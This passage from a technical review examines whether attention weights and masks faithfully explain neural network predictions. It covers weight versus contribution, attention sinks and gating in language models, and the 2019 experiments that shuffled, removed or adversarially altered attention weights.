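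Gates that draw on wider context do not have this protection. In the dot-product network of Jetley and colleagues, a background that looks dark in the heatmap can still redirect the mask through the global vector. Their swap of global vectors confirms this with example images, but they did not measure how often it affected the predicted class. The additive network lacks this particular route, yet the background might look equally dark in both networks' heatmaps.

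Defenders of masks can reply that the premise concerns only the part of the network after the mask. If the mask is held at the values the network computed, and no connection bypasses it, the score depends only on the masked features. This is correct, and it is enough for some purposes. But suppose that a ruler beside a skin lesion causes a network to open its gates along the lesion's edge. The ruler's own gate stays closed, so the heatmap shows a bright edge and a dark ruler. The network did compute the score from features at the edge, but the diagnosis might have been different without the ruler, which a doctor would want to know.

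### Weight and contribution

The three locations in the earlier example had attention weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. With the same weights but different features, the locations might contribute 0.1, 3 and 0 to the score for "dog" before weighting. After weighting, they contribute 0.07, 0.73 and 0. The second location then supplies more than 90% of the score, although the first has almost three times its weight.

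In *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, Chaszczewicz (2023) calls it abstract and ill-defined to interpret attention weights as importance. The example shows one reason. "Influence" can mean how much a location adds to the score, or how much the score would change if something about the location changed. If $v_k$ is what location $k$ would add at full weight and $c_k$ is its compatibility score, then the effect of a small rise in $c_k$ on the class score $s$ is

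$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial c_k} = a_k\,(v_k - s)$$

The class score is 0.80 in this case, which gives the following values:

| Location | Attention weight | Contribution to the score | Effect of raising its compatibility score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.07 | −0.47 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.73 | +0.54 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0 | −0.07 |

Increasing the largest weight lowers the dog score because it takes weight from the second location. The third location adds nothing to the dog score, whatever its weight, but raising its compatibility score from 0 to 2 would lower the dog score from 0.80 to 0.51.

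For the networks of Jetley and colleagues, the contributions are easy to calculate exactly because a linear layer follows the masked average. Location $i$ adds $a_i \langle w, \ell_i \rangle$ to a class score, where $w$ holds the layer's weights for that class. These contributions add up to the class score, apart from a constant. They also differ between classes and can be negative, neither of which a mask can show.

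Transformers have many nonlinear layers after each mask, so no such exact split exists. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) proposed an approximate correction in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*. A head's output is a weighted sum of transformed vectors, and they measured the length of each term instead of its weight alone:

$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j) \qquad\qquad \text{contribution of } j = \|\alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j)\|$$

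Here $f(x_j)$ is word $j$'s value vector after multiplication by the head's output matrix. A gradient taken at this point would not supply the missing factor because, like the weight, it does not depend on the vector's size. Kobayashi and colleagues point out that the gradient of $ka$ with respect to $a$ is $k$, however large $a$ is.

They applied the measure to BERT, a language model with 12 layers of 12 heads, on 992 passages from Wikipedia. Earlier researchers had found that BERT put very large weights on the separator, a marker that follows each paragraph, and that changing those weights did not affect how the model filled in missing words. This is because separators with large weights tended to have short vectors (a rank correlation of −0.69), so the two factors largely cancelled out. BERT also gave common words shorter vectors, which reduced their contribution. A word's rarity had a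 correlation of 0.75 with the length of its vector but only 0.06 with its weight, so a map of the weights would not show this reduction.

The correction also helped in a German-to-English translation system, where the researchers used attention to match German words with English ones. In the best layer, choosing the word with the largest weight gave an alignment error rate of 29.8, and choosing the longest weighted vector gave 25.0. Two standard alignment programs scored 28.4 and 21.0. Like the overlap with object outlines, this comparison with a reference alignment measures plausibility, so BERT's separators provide better evidence about faithfulness.

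Length also has a weakness, because it ignores direction. If the third location in the dog example had a vector of length 10 pointing in a direction irrelevant to dogs, its weighted length would be 0.90. It would rank above a second location with a vector of length 3, even though it would add nothing to the dog score.

Weights are a better guide to contribution for ordinary words than for the separator. Within a typical BERT head, the vectors' lengths varied by about 22% around their mean, and for ordinary words they had almost no correlation with the weights (−0.06). A word with ten times the weight of another will therefore usually contribute more. The dot-product score of Jetley and colleagues also grows with the magnitude of the local vector, so large weights should coincide with large vectors more often. The premise is a fair rule of thumb when the vectors have similar lengths, but those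 lengths need to be checked.

### Attention sinks in language models

The mismatch between weight and contribution is greatest in large language models. Many of their heads put most of their weight on the first token (word or part of a word) in a text, whatever its meaning. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a standard model with 15 billion parameters, the first token received 46.7% of the attention weight on average and 83% in layer 21.

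Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, describe how a sink works. Softmax weights must sum to 1 even when the text contains nothing relevant to a head. The surplus goes to the first token, whose value vector is close to zero, so it adds almost nothing. The head's output is then approximately

$$o = (1 - a_{\text{sink}}) \sum_{j \neq \text{sink}} \tilde{a}_j v_j \qquad\qquad \tilde{a}_j = \frac{a_j}{1 - a_{\text{sink}}}$$

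The factor $1 - a_{\text{sink}}$ acts as a gate on the whole head. With a sink weight of 0.83, the average over the remaining tokens reaches the output at 17% of its strength. A word with a weight of 0.05 would look negligible in a heatmap of this head, but it has 29% of the weight not assigned to the sink.

For some tasks, a softmax model cannot avoid attention sinks. Ran-Milo (2026) proved this in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* for a task in which a model must output the average of the preceding tokens at a trigger token and zero everywhere else. At the other positions, the attention weights must still sum to 1. If much of the weight went to ordinary tokens, their value vectors would have to be near zero to keep the output at zero, but then the model could not average their content at the trigger. A one-layer model must therefore put nearly all the weight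 on the first token, which has no content in this task. A model with several layers needs a sink in at least one of them. ReLU attention, whose weights need not sum to 1, can solve the task with no weight on the first token.

The task is artificial, but some heads in real models behave similarly. Ran-Milo cites a head in Gemma 7B that becomes active at apostrophes and otherwise puts its weight on the first token, and one in Llama 2-7B that is active on computer code and dormant on ordinary prose. A large weight on one token does not by itself prove that a head is dormant. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) also requires a condition on the length of the token's value vector and tests the interpretation by intervention.

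A sink also has more influence than its small contribution suggests. Fu and colleagues set the first token's value vector to zero and found a negligible loss of performance. But *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that removing the first token can substantially degrade a model trained to rely on it. The two results are compatible because zeroing the value vector leaves the attention weights unchanged, whereas removing the token makes the softmax distribute the sink's weight among the other tokens. If the sink's weight were 0.83, removing it would make every other weight almost six times as large, and a nearly dormant head would become fully active. The first token therefore matters through the mask, which is the second route in the derivative above, and hardly at all through its features.

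### Gates on the output of a head

If sinks exist because a head has no other way to output nothing, then providing another way should remove them. Qiu and colleagues did this by adding a sigmoid gate after the weighted average:

$$Y' = Y \odot \sigma(X W_\theta)$$

Here $Y$ is the head's output, $X$ holds the vectors of the current tokens, $W_\theta$ is a learned matrix, and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. The gate can reduce the output to almost zero without changing the attention weights. The researchers trained several versions of the 15-billion-parameter model. Perplexity in the table measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

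| Gate | Average gate value | Weight on first token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 46.7% | 6.026 |
| Separate value for each entry of each head's output | 0.116 | 4.8% | 5.761 |
| One value per head | 0.172 | 7.3% | 5.792 |
| Same values for all heads | 0.271 | 30.1% | 5.801 |
| On the value vectors, before averaging | 0.221 | 29.7% | 5.820 |
| Same values for every input | 0.335 | 36.4% | 5.917 |
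| Never below 0.5 | 0.653 | 45.1% | 5.900 |

The sink almost disappeared only when each head had its own gate, the gate depended on the current token, and it could close nearly completely. This fits the idea that the sink served as an off switch. But removing the sink does not seem to be the main reason predictions improved. With a gate shared by all heads, the model still put 30.1% of the attention weight on the first token, yet its perplexity was almost the same as with one gate value per head. Qiu and colleagues attribute the gains partly to the nonlinearity that a gate adds.

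A heatmap from a gated model can be just as misleading about contribution, even though it looks cleaner. *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026) treats both sinks and output gates as ways for a head to abstain. A sink makes it visible in the mask whether the head is active, but an output gate stores that information separately, so a head whose gate is almost closed may still have a sharp, sensible-looking pattern of weights. In a gated model, a word's contribution is the product of the gate, the weight and its value vector. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) found that gating also weakens the gradients that reach the value vectors through a sink, so explanations based on those gradients would probably change as well.

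The problem affects released models. According to Fu and colleagues, Qwen3-Next uses output gates, while GPT-OSS includes an extra learned score in the denominator of the softmax, so the weights on actual tokens sum to less than 1. If the tokens' scores are 2, 1 and 0 and the extra score is 2, the tokens' weights are 0.40, 0.15 and 0.05, and the remaining 0.40 is assigned to no token. In models of all three kinds, the researchers found many heads with very low gate values, whether explicit or implied by a sink. Averaging the heatmaps over all heads would count these heads as much as the active ones.

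The results on gating may not extend to current deployments. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) notes that the evidence covers standard softmax models on texts of up to 128,000 tokens, and that current deployments differ in both architecture and text length.

### Where a masked feature comes from

Even an exact list of contributions refers to features, whose receptive fields may cover much of the input. In the VGG networks of Jetley and colleagues, with 3-by-3 windows and the shrinking steps in their new positions, the receptive field of a local vector is 15 by 15 pixels at the 7th layer, 28 by 28 at the 10th and 54 by 54 at the 13th. CIFAR images are 32 by 32, so a bright spot in the mask at the 10th layer can depend on about three quarters of the image, and the field at the 13th layer is wider than the image. The bird photographs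 were 80 by 80, so the field at the 10th layer covered about 12% of the image. A mask at that layer that was bright around the eye and beak therefore gave more information about location than a similar mask on a CIFAR image would.

Receptive fields overstate the mixing, because they include every pixel that could have any effect. Pixels near the middle usually have more effect than those at the edge, since more routes through the layers lead from them to the feature. For example, in one dimension, with seven layers of three-wide windows, there are 393 routes from the middle pixel and only one from the outermost pixel. This makes the heatmap's location more credible but doesn't guarantee it, because training can still give pixels at the edge a large effect.

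Transformers can mix information over any distance in a single layer. Suppose a review contains "not good". In the first layer, the position of "good" takes 60% of its new vector from "not" and 40% from "good", while the position of "not" keeps only its own content. In the second layer, the position used for the prediction puts a weight of 0.9 on "good" and 0.1 on "not". A heatmap of the second layer makes the prediction appear to depend almost entirely on "good". Tracing the weights back through both layers attributes $0.9 \times 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.64$ to "not" and 0.36 to "good".

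This calculation leaves out residual connections, which help each position retain information about its own token. If the first layer weights the old and new vectors equally, "good" accounts for 0.63 and "not" for 0.37. The heatmap ranks the words correctly but still omits more than a third of the basis for the prediction.

Masks in earlier and later layers can also refer to different words. In the translation system that Kobayashi and colleagues studied, earlier layers linked German words to the English word the system had just received as input, and later layers linked them to the word it was about to produce. For example, when the system had just received "a" and was about to produce "student", earlier heads put their weight on "ein" and later heads on "Schüler". Someone who assumed that every layer worked the same way would misread many of the masks.

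Image transformers also have attention sinks, and Ran-Milo cites work in which they fell on irrelevant parts of the image. A bright patch of empty sky in an attention heatmap might therefore mean that the sky mattered, or only that the head assigned surplus weight there.

The most direct solution is to apply the mask to the input itself, before any mixing. For text, a hard mask on the words can do this. A selector network chooses some of the words, and a predictor network receives only those words, with no information from the other words mixed into them.

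### From what was let through to why

In *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021) accept that the selected words cause the prediction in models of this kind, but deny that this makes the words an explanation. Their reason is that the selector is a neural network that has processed the whole text, and its choice may even encode a prediction it has already made. If nobody understands why the selector chose these words, they argue, taking its choice at face value is not really different from doing the same with an ordinary network's prediction.

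The selected words have been compared to the last feature vector in an image classifier. The final layer receives only that vector, and similar images tend to have similar vectors. Yet researchers rarely treat the vector as an explanation, because an unexplained network produced it. The comparison is imperfect because people can read a selected phrase but not a list of feature values. A readable phrase gives them something to check, but it doesn't show why the selector left out the rest.

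To see whether people could understand a selector, Zheng and colleagues trained two models that each selected about a quarter of the words in film reviews and rated the reviews' sentiment on a five-point scale. They then replaced single words with close synonyms, such as "story" with "narrative". Human raters checked 100 replacements and judged that 91 left the sentiment unchanged, and that in all 91 the same selected words would still support the prediction. Counting only cases where the predicted label stayed the same, the selection still changed after 33.5% of the replacements in the more accurate model and 22.6% in the other. In the more accurate model, over 70% of the changes affected words other than the one replaced.

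The researchers also showed graduate students with machine-learning knowledge ten of the models' real selections, then asked them to match selections to the original and altered sentences. The students got 45 of 80 right, close to chance, which shows that seeing a few masks gave them little ability to predict the next one. The study was small, and two selections that differ by one word are hard to tell apart, so it doesn't prove that selectors can't be understood.

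The same objection applies to soft masks, even when the scoring step is as simple as it is in the additive network of Jetley and colleagues. The scored features come from seven or more layers of learned processing, and the mask doesn't explain why a patch produced them. A mask also shows which location mattered but not which of its properties did. If the mask highlights an ear, the ear might have mattered for its shape, its colour or the texture of its fur. Woods and colleagues criticised heatmaps in general for this, saying that they convey little beyond a rough silhouette.

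One could answer that every explanation leaves some questions unanswered, and that a partial one can still be useful. The students who saw that the wolf classifier depended on snow did not need to know how it detected snow, or why it had learned to, before they stopped trusting it. The location was enough because the background should not have affected the answer. They would have learned much less from a heatmap over the animal, since a classifier can use the right region for a bad reason. So a mask that satisfies the first three premises can provide good grounds for rejecting a model, but only weak grounds for trusting one.

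## Experiments that alter attention weights

In 2019, four groups of researchers tested attention weights by changing them and recording the effect on the output. Most of their models were small recurrent networks, which transformers have since largely replaced, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. The methods are still used, though, and the groups disagreed mostly about what a mask must do to count as an explanation.

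A recurrent network processes a text one word at a time, updating a vector at each word. The usual model in these experiments, a bidirectional LSTM, processes the text in both directions and joins the two vectors at each word, so each joined vector can carry information from the whole text. A softmax mask takes a weighted average of these vectors, and a final layer turns the average into a prediction.

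### Agreement with other measures of importance

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention weights explain predictions, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions. They tested both ideas on networks that classified single texts, such as film reviews, news articles and hospital discharge summaries, and on networks that answered questions about a passage or judged whether one sentence followed from another.

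The attention weights were compared with two measures of each word's importance. The gradient measure is the slope of the output with respect to each word, calculated with the attention weights held fixed, so it leaves out any influence a word has through those weights. The leave-one-out measure is the change in the output when a word is deleted and the network is run again, so it includes that influence as well as the word's direct influence.

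The researchers used Kendall's $\tau$ to compare two rankings of the words. It is the share of word pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A $\tau$ of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If there are no ties, a $\tau$ of 0.37 means that the rankings agree on about 69% of pairs. The table gives average values for some of the tasks, with a range where the result differed between predicted classes. The "separate words" network processes each word without information from its neighbours.

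| Task | Gradient, recurrent network | Leave-one-out, recurrent network | Gradient, separate words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Single sentences from reviews (SST) | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
| Hockey or baseball | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes in discharge summaries | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Questions on CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
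| Whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI) | 0.36–0.42 | 0.43–0.44 | 0.53–0.59 |

In recurrent networks, the attention weights agreed only weakly with either measure. They agreed much better when each vector contained only its own word, which suggests that mixing words before applying the mask caused much of the disagreement. The networks that kept words separate were about as accurate on classification but markedly worse at answering questions, so their higher agreement on the CNN articles comes from a weaker model.

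Jain and Wallace acknowledged that Kendall's $\tau$ counts every pair of words, including pairs of irrelevant words whose order is mostly noise. It could therefore be low even if the weights correctly picked out the few most important words. But noise should also have reduced the agreement between the gradient and leave-one-out measures, and these two agreed with each other better than the weights agreed with either, by more than 0.2 on average. The sentence-pair task was the only exception.

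Neither measure is a ground truth, though. In *Are Interpretations Fairly Evaluated?*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2020) compared six methods of ranking words under three definitions of importance. These defined importance as the effect of shifting the words' vectors slightly, replacing whole vectors with zeros, or blocking attention weights. Each method tended to do best under the definition it came from, so attention weights did best when importance meant the effect of blocking attention. Attention's weak agreement with gradients may therefore be partly because the two methods measure different things. This defence does not support reading a heatmap as showing which words would change the output if removed, because the leave-one-out measure tests that directly.

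### Removing the highest weights

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, applied a less demanding test. They ignored everything before the mask and tested only whether vectors with larger weights had more effect on the model's output. Their method sets chosen weights to zero, rescales the rest to sum to 1, and runs the final layer again. Without the rescaling, the weighted average would shrink toward zero, and the final layer would receive inputs unlike any it received in training.

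They trained classifiers to sort questions from Yahoo Answers into ten topics and to predict the ratings of reviews from IMDB, Amazon and Yelp. Some networks had one mask over all the words. Others were hierarchical, with a mask over the words of each sentence and another over the sentences. In these, the researchers altered only the mask over the sentences.

Removing the part with the highest weight usually affected the output more than removing a random part. When it didn't, the two weights tended to be nearly equal. But even when the highest weight exceeded the random part's weight by 0.4, the difference in effect was often close to zero. In about 8% to 12% of the documents given to the hierarchical recurrent networks, removing the highest-weighted sentence changed the predicted class but removing a random one did not. In 84% to 90%, neither removal changed it. This is surprising because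 these networks typically spread their attention over ten sentences or fewer.

Serrano and Smith then removed parts in order until the predicted class changed. If a ranking puts the parts that matter at the top, few removals should be enough. They tried four orders:

- descending attention weight
- random order
- the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight
- that gradient multiplied by the weight

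Ranking by attention weight changed the decision with fewer removals than random order, but often needed many more than ranking by gradient. The researchers tested 16 networks that mixed information between words before applying the mask. In every one, the gradient ranking changed the decision sooner for at least 1.6 times as many documents as the attention ranking did. Ranking by the gradient multiplied by the attention weight often worked slightly better than the gradient alone.

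This result fits the difference between a location's weight and its contribution to the score. In the earlier example of the dog classifier, the location with a weight of 0.67 added almost nothing to the dog score. Removing it and rescaling the other weights would raise the score from 0.80 to about 2.19, while doing the same with the location weighted 0.24 would lower it to about 0.09. The gradient with respect to a weight depends on what the vector would add to the score, which the mask does not show. The finding does not contradict the result of Liu and colleagues, because they compared attention only with gradients taken with respect to the words.

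Recurrent networks with one mask over all the words often kept their decisions until most of the words were removed, even though a softmax usually gives only a few words substantial weight. Decisions changed much sooner in networks where each vector drew on only two neighbours on either side, and sooner still where words did not mix at all. This is probably because recurrent networks copy the important information to many positions, so removing a few has little effect. In the networks without mixing, ranking the vectors by attention weight worked about as well as ranking them by gradient, or better. Without mixing, the single-mask networks were between 3.2 and 6.4 percentage points less accurate.

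These counts leave out documents whose predicted class never changed, even after every part was removed. They also depend on the small number of classes, only five or ten. In translation, almost any change might produce a different word, so a changed decision would be weak evidence of importance.

### Shuffled weights and adversarial weights

To test whether different weights lead to different predictions, Jain and Wallace kept the word vectors fixed and randomly shuffled the weights among them, 100 times per text. They measured the change in the prediction by the total variation distance (TVD), half the sum of the absolute changes in the class probabilities. With two classes, it equals the change in the probability of either one. For many texts, the median change was small even when a single word had most of the weight before shuffling.

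They also searched for the most different set of weights that left the output almost unchanged. They called such weights adversarial, although the search leaves the input text alone and changes only the mask. In simplified form, the search for new weights $\alpha'$ to replace the original weights $\alpha$ is

$$\max_{\alpha'} \; \text{JSD}(\alpha', \alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{TVD}\big(\hat{y}(\alpha'), \hat{y}(\alpha)\big) \leq \epsilon$$

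Here $\hat{y}$ is the output, and the tolerance $\epsilon$ was 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for questions. The Jensen-Shannon divergence, JSD, measures how much two masks differ:

$$\text{JSD}(\alpha', \alpha) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \alpha'_i \ln\frac{\alpha'_i}{m_i} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \alpha_i \ln\frac{\alpha_i}{m_i} \qquad\qquad m_i = \tfrac{1}{2}(\alpha'_i + \alpha_i)$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence between two masks is 0 if they are identical and about 0.69 if they have no word in common. For many texts, the search for adversarial masks came close to this maximum.

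One negative film review contained the words "what a waste of time". The original mask highlighted "waste", and the network gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive. A different mask highlighted "was" and produced the same probability. Shuffling the attention weights for this review changed the output by a median of only 0.006.

Such masks are easy to find because many different sets of weights give the same score. Suppose three words would add 3, 2 and 1 to the score at full weight. Weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 give a score of 2, and so do weights of 0.5, 0 and 0.5, although the word that had most of the weight now has none. The divergence between the two masks is 0.42. A new set of weights has to sum to 1 and reproduce one score, and an average IMDB review has 179 weights that can be adjusted. If the vectors all contain much the same information, almost any weights will give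 about the same score.

The diabetes task was an exception. When a network had predicted diabetes, changing the weights often changed the prediction considerably. Jain and Wallace suggested that a few words in a discharge summary are very strong evidence of the disease, so the prediction depends on them.

### Whether a second mask refutes the first

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted that the correlations were weak but rejected the argument from alternative masks. They replied that a mask can be *an* explanation without being the only possible one. Suppose a review calls a film both boring and badly acted, and either complaint would be enough for a negative prediction. Even if the network could have relied on the complaint about acting, it may still have relied on the one about boredom.

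They also objected that the alternative masks did not come from any network. The part that computes the weights is trained together with the rest of the model, but Jain and Wallace disconnected it and chose new weights separately for each text. With so much freedom, finding an alternative is unsurprising. Jain and Wallace acknowledged that the network might be very unlikely to produce such weights.

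The existence of another mask with the same prediction cannot prove that the actual mask played no part in it. But readers of a heatmap usually assume that the network gave its answer because the weight fell on the highlighted words. If the weight could fall almost anywhere without changing the answer, this stronger assumption is false, regardless of which weights the network would have produced on its own.

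The example of the two complaints can explain some of these cases, because the weight may move from one good reason to another. It cannot explain a mask that highlights "was", which is no reason to dislike a film. The vector at "was" probably contained information from the surrounding words. If so, the mask may correctly show which vector the network used, but the heatmap is misleading because it labels that vector with a single word.

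The objection also does not apply to the removal experiments, which start from the network's own weights and do not assume that only one explanation can be right. Wiegreffe and Pinter agreed that Jain and Wallace's demand for a unique explanation makes sense if an explanation has to be faithful, but argued that if it only has to be plausible, the demand is misplaced and people would have to judge the masks.

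### Four tests of a trained mask

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests and ran them on Jain and Wallace's two-class tasks. One test trains the network with the same weight on every word. If the network does just as well, it didn't need the mask, and there is little point in reading the mask as an explanation. The F1 score fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on news topics, and from 0.942 to 0.934 on hockey and baseball. They concluded that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it" and dropped both tasks. The sports task, which hardly needed attention, had also produced Jain and Wallace's lowest correlations between attention weights and gradients.

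To measure how much masks vary by chance, the researchers trained eight networks that differed only in their random starting values. The masks were surprisingly similar for short review sentences but varied widely for patients without diabetes. Finding a very different mask for such a patient is therefore less impressive than it looks. A heatmap for one of these patients also depends partly on the random start, so one network's mask cannot show which parts of the record indicate that the patient is healthy.

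The third test transfers the recurrent network's attention weights to a smaller, simpler network that processes each word separately and then averages the results. The researchers fixed these weights in advance and compared this network with versions that used uniform weights or learned their own. The table gives the F1 scores for these versions and the recurrent network. The last column is for the fourth test.

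| Task | Recurrent, learned weights | Recurrent, uniform | Simple, uniform | Simple, own weights | Simple, recurrent network's weights | Simple, adversarial network's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.699 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.920 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.817 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.888 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

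On every task, the simple model performed better with the recurrent network's weights than with weights it learned itself. The recurrent network's weights are therefore far from arbitrary, and they tend to fall on words that are informative on their own. This shows that the weights are useful to a second model, but not that the recurrent network based its decisions on those words. Because the recurrent network read the whole text, its weights may also carry information that the simple model could not have obtained from separate words.

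For the fourth test, the researchers trained a whole network to imitate another network's predictions while using a different mask. With $a$ for the new network and $b$ for the original, the loss for each text was

$$L = \text{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda \sum_i \alpha_{a,i} \ln\frac{\alpha_{a,i}}{\alpha_{b,i}}$$

The first term penalizes differences in the output, the second rewards differences in the mask, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The new network has to compute all its masks with one set of weights, so training cannot adjust the mask for each text independently, which Jain and Wallace's search could do.

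The researchers could still change the masks a great deal. On all four tasks in the table, they found networks whose masks differed from the originals by an average divergence above 0.4, with F1 scores as good as before. On IMDB, a network reached a divergence of 0.615 and still scored 0.905. The mask was harder to change without lowering the score on Diabetes, where F1 had fallen to 0.690 at a divergence of 0.646. Changing the mask hurt performance more than Jain and Wallace's search had suggested, but the loss was often small.

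The simple model usually performed poorly with the weights of these adversarial networks. On IMDB, it scored 0.700 with them and 0.863 with uniform weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter took this as evidence that the original masks had learned something meaningful that the adversarial ones lacked. This is true of the relation between words and labels, but it creates a problem for reading masks as explanations. With its own mask, the adversarial IMDB network predicted as accurately as the original network, even though its weights fell on words that were little use by themselves. The network used this mask to make its predictions, yet a heatmap of the mask would mislead readers. Other researchers later trained masks to mislead people on purpose.

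### Attention over one text as a gate

Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, thought that both sides were partly right and that the answer depended on the task. Jain and Wallace, and Serrano and Smith, had drawn their conclusions largely from classifying single texts. Vashishth and colleagues argued that attention in such tasks is only a gating unit, and that its weights should not be read as explanations of the model's predictions.

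In the single-text networks, the score of word $i$ depends on its vector $h_i$ and on learned numbers that are the same for every text:

$$g(h_i) = c^\top \tanh(W h_i + b) \qquad\qquad \alpha_i = \frac{\exp(g(h_i))}{\sum_j \exp(g(h_j))}$$

A standard gating unit computes $f(x) \odot \sigma(g(x))$, the elementwise product of a transformed input and a gate computed from the same input. If $f$ leaves its input unchanged and a softmax replaces the sigmoid, the result is the masked vector $\alpha_i h_i$.

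Replacing the sigmoid with a softmax is a real change, because each weight then depends on the scores of all the other words. The comparison becomes exact if the shared denominator is written separately:

$$\sum_i \alpha_i h_i = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_i \exp(g(h_i))\, h_i \qquad\qquad Z = \sum_j \exp(g(h_j))$$

Each vector is multiplied by a positive number that depends only on that vector, and the sum is then divided by $Z$. The additive network of Jetley and colleagues does the same, since it compares every location with the same fixed list of weights.

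With two texts, the score also depends on a vector $q$ that summarizes the second one:

$$g(h_i, q) = c^\top \tanh(W_1 h_i + W_2 q)$$

The same word can now receive a high weight for one question and a low weight for another, so no function of $h_i$ alone can produce the gate. In Jetley and colleagues' additive formula, the global vector cancelled out because it added the same amount to every score. Here $q$ does not cancel, because the formula applies the nonlinear tanh function to the sum before multiplying by $c$, so the effect of $q$ differs from word to word. In translation, the summary of the output so far takes the place of $q$, and both the summary and the mask change after every word the system produces.

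### Results for one text, two texts and translation

Vashishth and colleagues replaced the learned weights with uniform ones, either in both training and testing or in testing only. They also shuffled the learned weights in testing. The table gives the accuracy for networks with additive attention. The last row instead gives BLEU scores, which measure on a scale of 0 to 100 how closely translations match a reference.

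| Task | Learned weights | Uniform throughout | Uniform in testing only | Shuffled in testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (one text) | 96.4 | 96.3 | 95.7 | 95.5 |
| Film reviews, IMDB (one text) | 90.7 | 89.9 | 84.4 | 85.6 |
| Yelp ratings (one text) | 66.7 | 66.2 | 60.4 | 58.9 |
| SNLI (two texts) | 75.7 | 33.9 | 32.8 | 34.7 |
| Questions on CNN articles (two texts) | 63.4 | 32.6 | 7.5 | 8.6 |
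| Simple questions, bAbI (two texts) | 96.1 | 51.7 | 32.7 | 28.3 |
| English–German captions (translation) | 31.3 | 20.9 | 1.9 | 1.6 |

The results differ greatly between tasks with one input text and tasks with two. Even on single-text tasks, shuffling the attention weights lowered the IMDB network's score by 5.1 points and the Yelp network's by 7.8, so a network trained with a mask depends on it to some extent. A network trained without a mask learns to perform adequately.

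The architecture alone can explain much of the collapse for paired texts. In the basic two-text network, the second text affects the output only through the weights. If the weights are uniform, the classifier receives a plain average of the first text and nothing from the second. Seeing only one sentence is not enough to tell whether one follows from the other, and SNLI has three labels in roughly equal numbers, so the 33.9% accuracy is about what guessing would achieve. The experiment therefore shows that the weights carry information the network needs, but not that the words with the highest weights are the reasons for its answer.

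People also judged whether the three words with the highest weights were relevant to the prediction. They saw 100 film reviews and 100 bAbI questions with the original weights, and another 100 of each with shuffled weights. With the original weights, they found the words relevant in 84% of the reviews and 98.5% of the questions. With shuffled weights, these figures fell to 12% and 22%. Shuffling reduced the network's accuracy only from 91% to 84% on the reviews, but from 98% to 24% on the questions.

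The judgements alone measure plausibility. They tell us about faithfulness only when combined with the shuffling, which shows that a sensible-looking mask on a review was mostly unnecessary for the answer. Vashishth and colleagues also noticed that the review masks highlighted both positive and negative emotional words. In a review that called a film great but added that it was "too bad" it was not available on home video, "great", "too" and "bad" had the highest weights. Such a mask shows where opinions occur, while the vectors encode whether each opinion is positive or negative.

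### Whether a gate can reflect the reasoning

Vashishth and colleagues concluded that attention weights over a single text do not reflect the reasoning behind a prediction, because they are only a gate. This does not follow, since every attention weight is a gate, whether the network reads one text or two. The derivation shows what the gate depends on, but not how much the gate affects the output.

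If a network closed all its gates except the one on "terrible", and the vector there contained only that word, the prediction would depend on "terrible" and the mask would correctly show it. The diabetes task comes close to this. Uniform weights clearly lowered the F1 score, and changing the mask often changed positive predictions, even though the task involves a single text. Redundancy explains the different results better than the number of texts does. A film review may express the same opinion in many places, and a recurrent network spreads it to the vectors at other words, while a discharge summary may mention diabetes only once.

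These networks need attention when they process two texts, but Jain and Wallace found correlations of only 0.20 between weights and gradients for the CNN questions, lower than for film reviews. A network can depend heavily on its mask even though its weights rank the words poorly.

Pawar, Palshikar and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting*, use a classifier to predict which laws apply to a case and offer the sentences with the highest weights as the explanation. Each law has its own masks, which compare every sentence with the text of that law. That text is the same in every case, so a sentence's score for a given law depends only on the sentence, and the derivation above would classify these masks as gates too. The model also computes each sentence's vector separately, so the vectors do not mix before the mask.

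For Indian criminal cases, removing the highlighted sentences changed 43% of the predictions, and keeping only those sentences preserved 71%. For cases from the European Court of Human Rights, the figures were 12% and 90%. A gate over a single text can therefore have a large effect on predictions. In the European cases, the highlighted sentences were usually enough for the prediction but rarely necessary, and the researchers suspect this is because long case descriptions repeat the same facts. They didn't compare the highlighted sentences with randomly chosen ones, a check that Serrano and Smith's results show to be important. Because most predictions survived without the highlighted sentences, keeping only random sentences might preserve many predictions too.

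### Attention as attribution in large language models

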